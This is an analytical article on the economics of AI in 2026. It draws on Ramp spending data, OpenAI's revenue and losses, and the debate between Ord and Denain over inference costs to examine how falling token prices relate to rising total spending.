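Total spending on AI and its use have both grown so far. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier and nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The company was cutting prices aggressively at the time, so use of its models probably grew faster than its revenue.

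Ramp, which handles card and bill payments for American businesses, can see what its customers pay for AI. Its report *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) puts the average price of a million tokens at $0.68 in September 2026, down 41% from the year's peak of $1.15 in March. At that rate the price would fall just under threefold in a year, though measuring from the peak makes the decline look steeper. In November, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) that the price had dropped another 21% in a month. Spending rose 1.65% in October to a new high. If the two figures cover the same purchases and the same weeks, businesses bought about 29% more tokens.

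Ramp's figure is an average across the models firms choose, so it falls when providers cut prices or when customers move to cheaper models. Both happened in 2026. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. Frontier models, the most capable and expensive ones, fell from 53% of the tokens firms used in August to 45% in September.

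Spending per employee has also risen since June, when The Next Web's *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month* reported Ramp's earlier figures.

| Firms, by AI spending | Monthly spending per employee, June report | October 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $7,500 | $10,200 | 36% |
| Top 10% | $611 | $801 | 31% |
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 | 43% |

The growth has not been steady. Spending by the top 1% of firms fell 9.7% in August, which Ramp attributes to summer holidays, falling prices and a shift to cheaper models. These firms provide about 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic get from businesses.

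According to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026), Altman said in June 2026 that the heaviest user inside OpenAI goes through about 100 billion tokens a month, compared with about 100,000 just over six years earlier. That is a millionfold increase, or nearly tenfold a year. But the figure describes one user at a company that makes its own tokens, so it is a poor guide to ordinary customers.

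### How a bill can grow while prices fall

Customers usually move to newer models rather than keep buying the same level of AI, and they give the newer models longer jobs. Reasoning models write more text before answering, and agents (models that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps) may read and write text at every step.

Suppose a firm uses a model to answer 100,000 customer emails a month, at 2,000 tokens each. It pays $1.42 per million tokens, the price Ramp found businesses were actually paying for GPT-5.5, so its 200 million tokens cost $284. A year later, a small model answers emails equally well at a tenth of the price, and the same work costs about $28. But the firm now also gives 1,000 programming jobs a month to an agent running on the newest model, which again costs $1.42 per million tokens. Each job takes a million tokens, so the jobs cost $1,420. The total bill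 is now about $1,448, five times what it was, and the firm's average price per token has fallen by only 15%, even though the price of the original level of AI fell tenfold, as Altman claims.

Gundlach and colleagues measured the same effect among record-holding models. The cost of running whichever model held the record on each of their three benchmarks rose by roughly 3x to 18x a year, even as the cost of matching an old score fell 5x to 10x. To show how both can happen, they give an example in which inference becomes 10x cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100x as much of it, so the new record costs 10x as much as the old one. The range is wide and the evidence is thin, since their data include only seven models that set a record on GPQA Diamond.

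Some of the progress in benchmark scores therefore comes from spending more. Among the best-value models, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast when the group held the cost of the test fixed. Holding cost fixed made much less difference in mathematics and programming, possibly because training improved models' skills there without directly making them more expensive to run. Zhu's estimates of cost per task are too uncertain to show whether it rose or fell across the market as a whole.

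Altman said in June 2026 that the cost of AI had never come up before but was now "all of a sudden a huge issue", Axios reported. It had become the second most common concern he heard from customers, after simplifying their AI workflows. He expects the next phase to be AI that runs constantly without waiting for a prompt, which would use many more tokens.

### Did lower prices cause the extra use?

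Most of these records show only that prices fell while use grew. OpenAI's strong quarter followed price cuts, but also new models and a push into agents, and any of the three could have brought in customers. Isolating the effect of price would require something like a sudden cut to one model's price while its quality and competitors stayed the same.

Another problem with Ramp's average price is that it partly depends on how customers use AI. Agents often reread the same material, and providers charge about a tenth of the usual rate for these repeated ("cached") tokens, according to Gundlach and colleagues. If Ramp counts cached tokens, a firm that starts using agents will buy more tokens at a lower average price even if no provider has changed its prices.

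There is better evidence that price affects which models firms choose. Businesses have told Ramp that they now set company-wide defaults to reduce the use of frontier models, because standard models perform well and cost less. This supports a weaker version of Altman's claim, since it shows that high bills limit the use of expensive models. It doesn't show how much more AI people use when it gets cheaper.

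Ramp's latest figures imply that token use grew 29% as the price fell 21%, which left total spending almost unchanged. Even if the lower price caused all of that growth, its effect on spending was small. Longer-term growth in spending is probably due in large part to new model capabilities.

Lower prices affect consumers' use of AI less directly. Most generative AI tools are free or nearly free, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, so a lower price per token changes little for the user. It may still increase use by letting companies offer more for free.

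Kharazian and Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' token use is stable through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, and that the weekend share is not rising. This pattern doesn't fit the popular explanation that the growth comes from agents working around the clock. Agents may still account for much of the growth, but mostly while people are at work to direct them.

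### Prices, costs and subsidies

Part of the fall in prices may come from investors' subsidies rather than a fall in the cost of providing AI, as Lehr objected. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $10.1 billion in the second, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026) describes this as an adjusted operating loss, based on figures in The Wall Street Journal. Adjusted figures usually leave out some expenses, so the full loss may be larger.

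The loss is still too small to explain most of the price decline. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, so with the same sales it could have broken even by roughly doubling its prices. Counting the whole loss as a subsidy to customers overstates the subsidy, because the company also spends heavily on training and research for future models. Even a subsidy that large could explain only one halving of prices. Subsidies could explain tenfold falls year after year only if OpenAI lost ever more on each sale, but its loss shrank relative to revenue, from about $1.50 per dollar in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. These figures are averages, however, and the company may subsidise some products much more than others.

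Open-weight models are a second reason to think that a large part of the price decline reflects lower costs. Competing hosts have little room to sell these models below cost for long, yet in data from Gundlach and colleagues, the best-value ones still became more than 4.5x cheaper a year.

This reply has limits. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given score fell only 1.2x a year on GPQA Diamond (with a 90% interval from a rise in cost to a 2.4x fall) and 2.7x a year on OTIS Mock AIME. Some hosts may also be charging low prices to win customers. Roytburg describes a brutal price war among Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Hosting prices also need not cover the cost of training, which the developer has already paid. The data end in November 2025, so they can't show whether the price cuts of 2026 reflect lower costs.

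### Ord and Denain on the cost of longer reasoning

Toby Ord and Epoch AI's Jean-Stanislas Denain disagree about how long new abilities will stay expensive. Ord's argument starts from how developers improve reasoning models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems correctly. This training improves the model's answers at a given length, but it also teaches the model to make good use of much longer answers.

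Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the model it was probably built on, to measure how much of the improvement came from longer reasoning. On the hardest tier of the MATH test, the score rose by 34 percentage points, but by only 6 when both models used the same number of tokens. The other 28 points came from reasoning up to 30 times as long, which costs up to 30 times as much each time the model is used. Longer reasoning also produced 15 of the 24 points gained on GPQA Diamond and 45 of the 49 on OTIS Mock AIME.

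A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers, but it pays for inference on every answer. A developer whose answers cost 30 times as much therefore can't make up the difference by selling more of them. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that more training will not remove the problem. In OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, using 100x more computing power for inference raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. Using 100x more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through training would take 10,000x more computing power. Ord concludes that developers will soon find further increases in reinforcement learning too expensive, and that most later gains from reasoning models will require much longer reasoning.

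Denain replied in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the burden is real but temporary. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost around three times as much, so the total cost fell only about 3x in eight months, or 5x a year. Denain roughly estimates that the general trend is a fall of 5x to 10x a year.

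He also doubts the 10,000x figure, because it relies on slopes read from a few data points and because better training methods could change the slope. He objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, but Ord's paper includes a version with relative numbers, which confirms that the axes span about 100x.

Denain has the stronger case on the cost of a fixed level of performance. The later 13x estimate from Emberson and Roodman, which uses much more data, supports him. He admits that the decline could slow, because very small models may never become good general agents, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of small models trained on the outputs of larger ones. But his reply doesn't change the fact that a customer who always wants the best model faces a new high price with each generation, as the rising cost of record scores shows.

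An agent that costs ten times as much to run may still be a bargain if it does a job that would take a person twenty times as long. Ord suspects that agents are becoming worse value, writing in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that the dollar cost of their tasks may be growing even faster than the tasks' length. Denain points out that Ord's analysis of agents covers only models that were state of the art at release, so it misses how quickly the same tasks become cheaper afterwards.

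### Access and safety

If prices keep falling, each new ability will quickly spread beyond the few customers who can afford it at first. Denain imagines an AI that can perfectly copy the web interface of a complex economic model, at a cost of $50,000. If the price fell tenfold a year, it would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Gundlach and colleagues see an opposite risk for the most advanced models. Many consumers can use them today, but if the cost of running them keeps rising, access may narrow to people and organisations with large budgets.

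The same pattern makes it harder to prepare for dangerous abilities. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier (2025) pointed out that reasoning models do better the more one spends on running them. An evaluator with a small budget may therefore miss what a model can do. Cottier estimated that thorough and timely testing could cost millions of dollars a year. Waiting would make the tests cheaper, but by then many more people could use the ability. The time to prepare may be short, since Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance.

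Expensive inference can also be a temporary barrier to misuse. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that a rapid increase in the computing power used to run deployed models would make open-weight models somewhat less important. Anyone can download such a model, but they still have to pay to run it. If Denain is right about prices, the barrier for any given ability will weaken considerably within a year or two.

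### Margins, data centres and the price of goods

Cheaper AI is good for customers but puts pressure on the margins of the companies that sell it. Kharazian told Roytburg that the market is starting to price tokens like a commodity. In September, businesses on Ramp paid an average of 48 cents per million tokens to OpenAI and 90 cents to Anthropic, down 38% and 22% since the start of August. New customers may not restore those margins. Between June and October, customer support grew from 0.8% to 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and Kharazian expects this work to suit cheap, fast models.

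The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, is less worried about competition from open-weight models, because the leading developers are also making a given level of performance cheaper. Customers also still pay extra for the best models. Frontier models took 69.5% of spending on Ramp in October, slightly more than in September.

Falling prices also weaken the case for some data-centre investment. Roytburg reports that companies such as CoreWeave have borrowed to build data centres before signing tenants, and that the bank Morgan Stanley considers up to $300 billion of bonds vulnerable if token prices fall. The effect on data-centre revenue depends on why prices fall. If each chip produces twice as many tokens, its owner can halve the price and earn the same amount, provided customers buy the extra tokens. But if competition halves the price and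 output stays the same, revenue halves. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6x in a year while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6x, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so each unit of computing power could handle about 1.8x as much agent work. That gain is smaller than the fall in Ramp's average price, which works out to nearly 3x a year. Smaller models, which get more tokens from each chip, could explain the rest, but so could lower profit margins.

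In *Three Observations*, Altman predicted that the price of many goods will eventually fall dramatically, because the costs of intelligence and energy limit so much of what people produce, but that luxury goods and scarce resources such as land might become much more expensive. How far a product's price falls depends on how much of that price pays for work that AI can do. If that share is 20%, even free AI would cut the price by only 20%, unless it also found a cheaper way to make the product.
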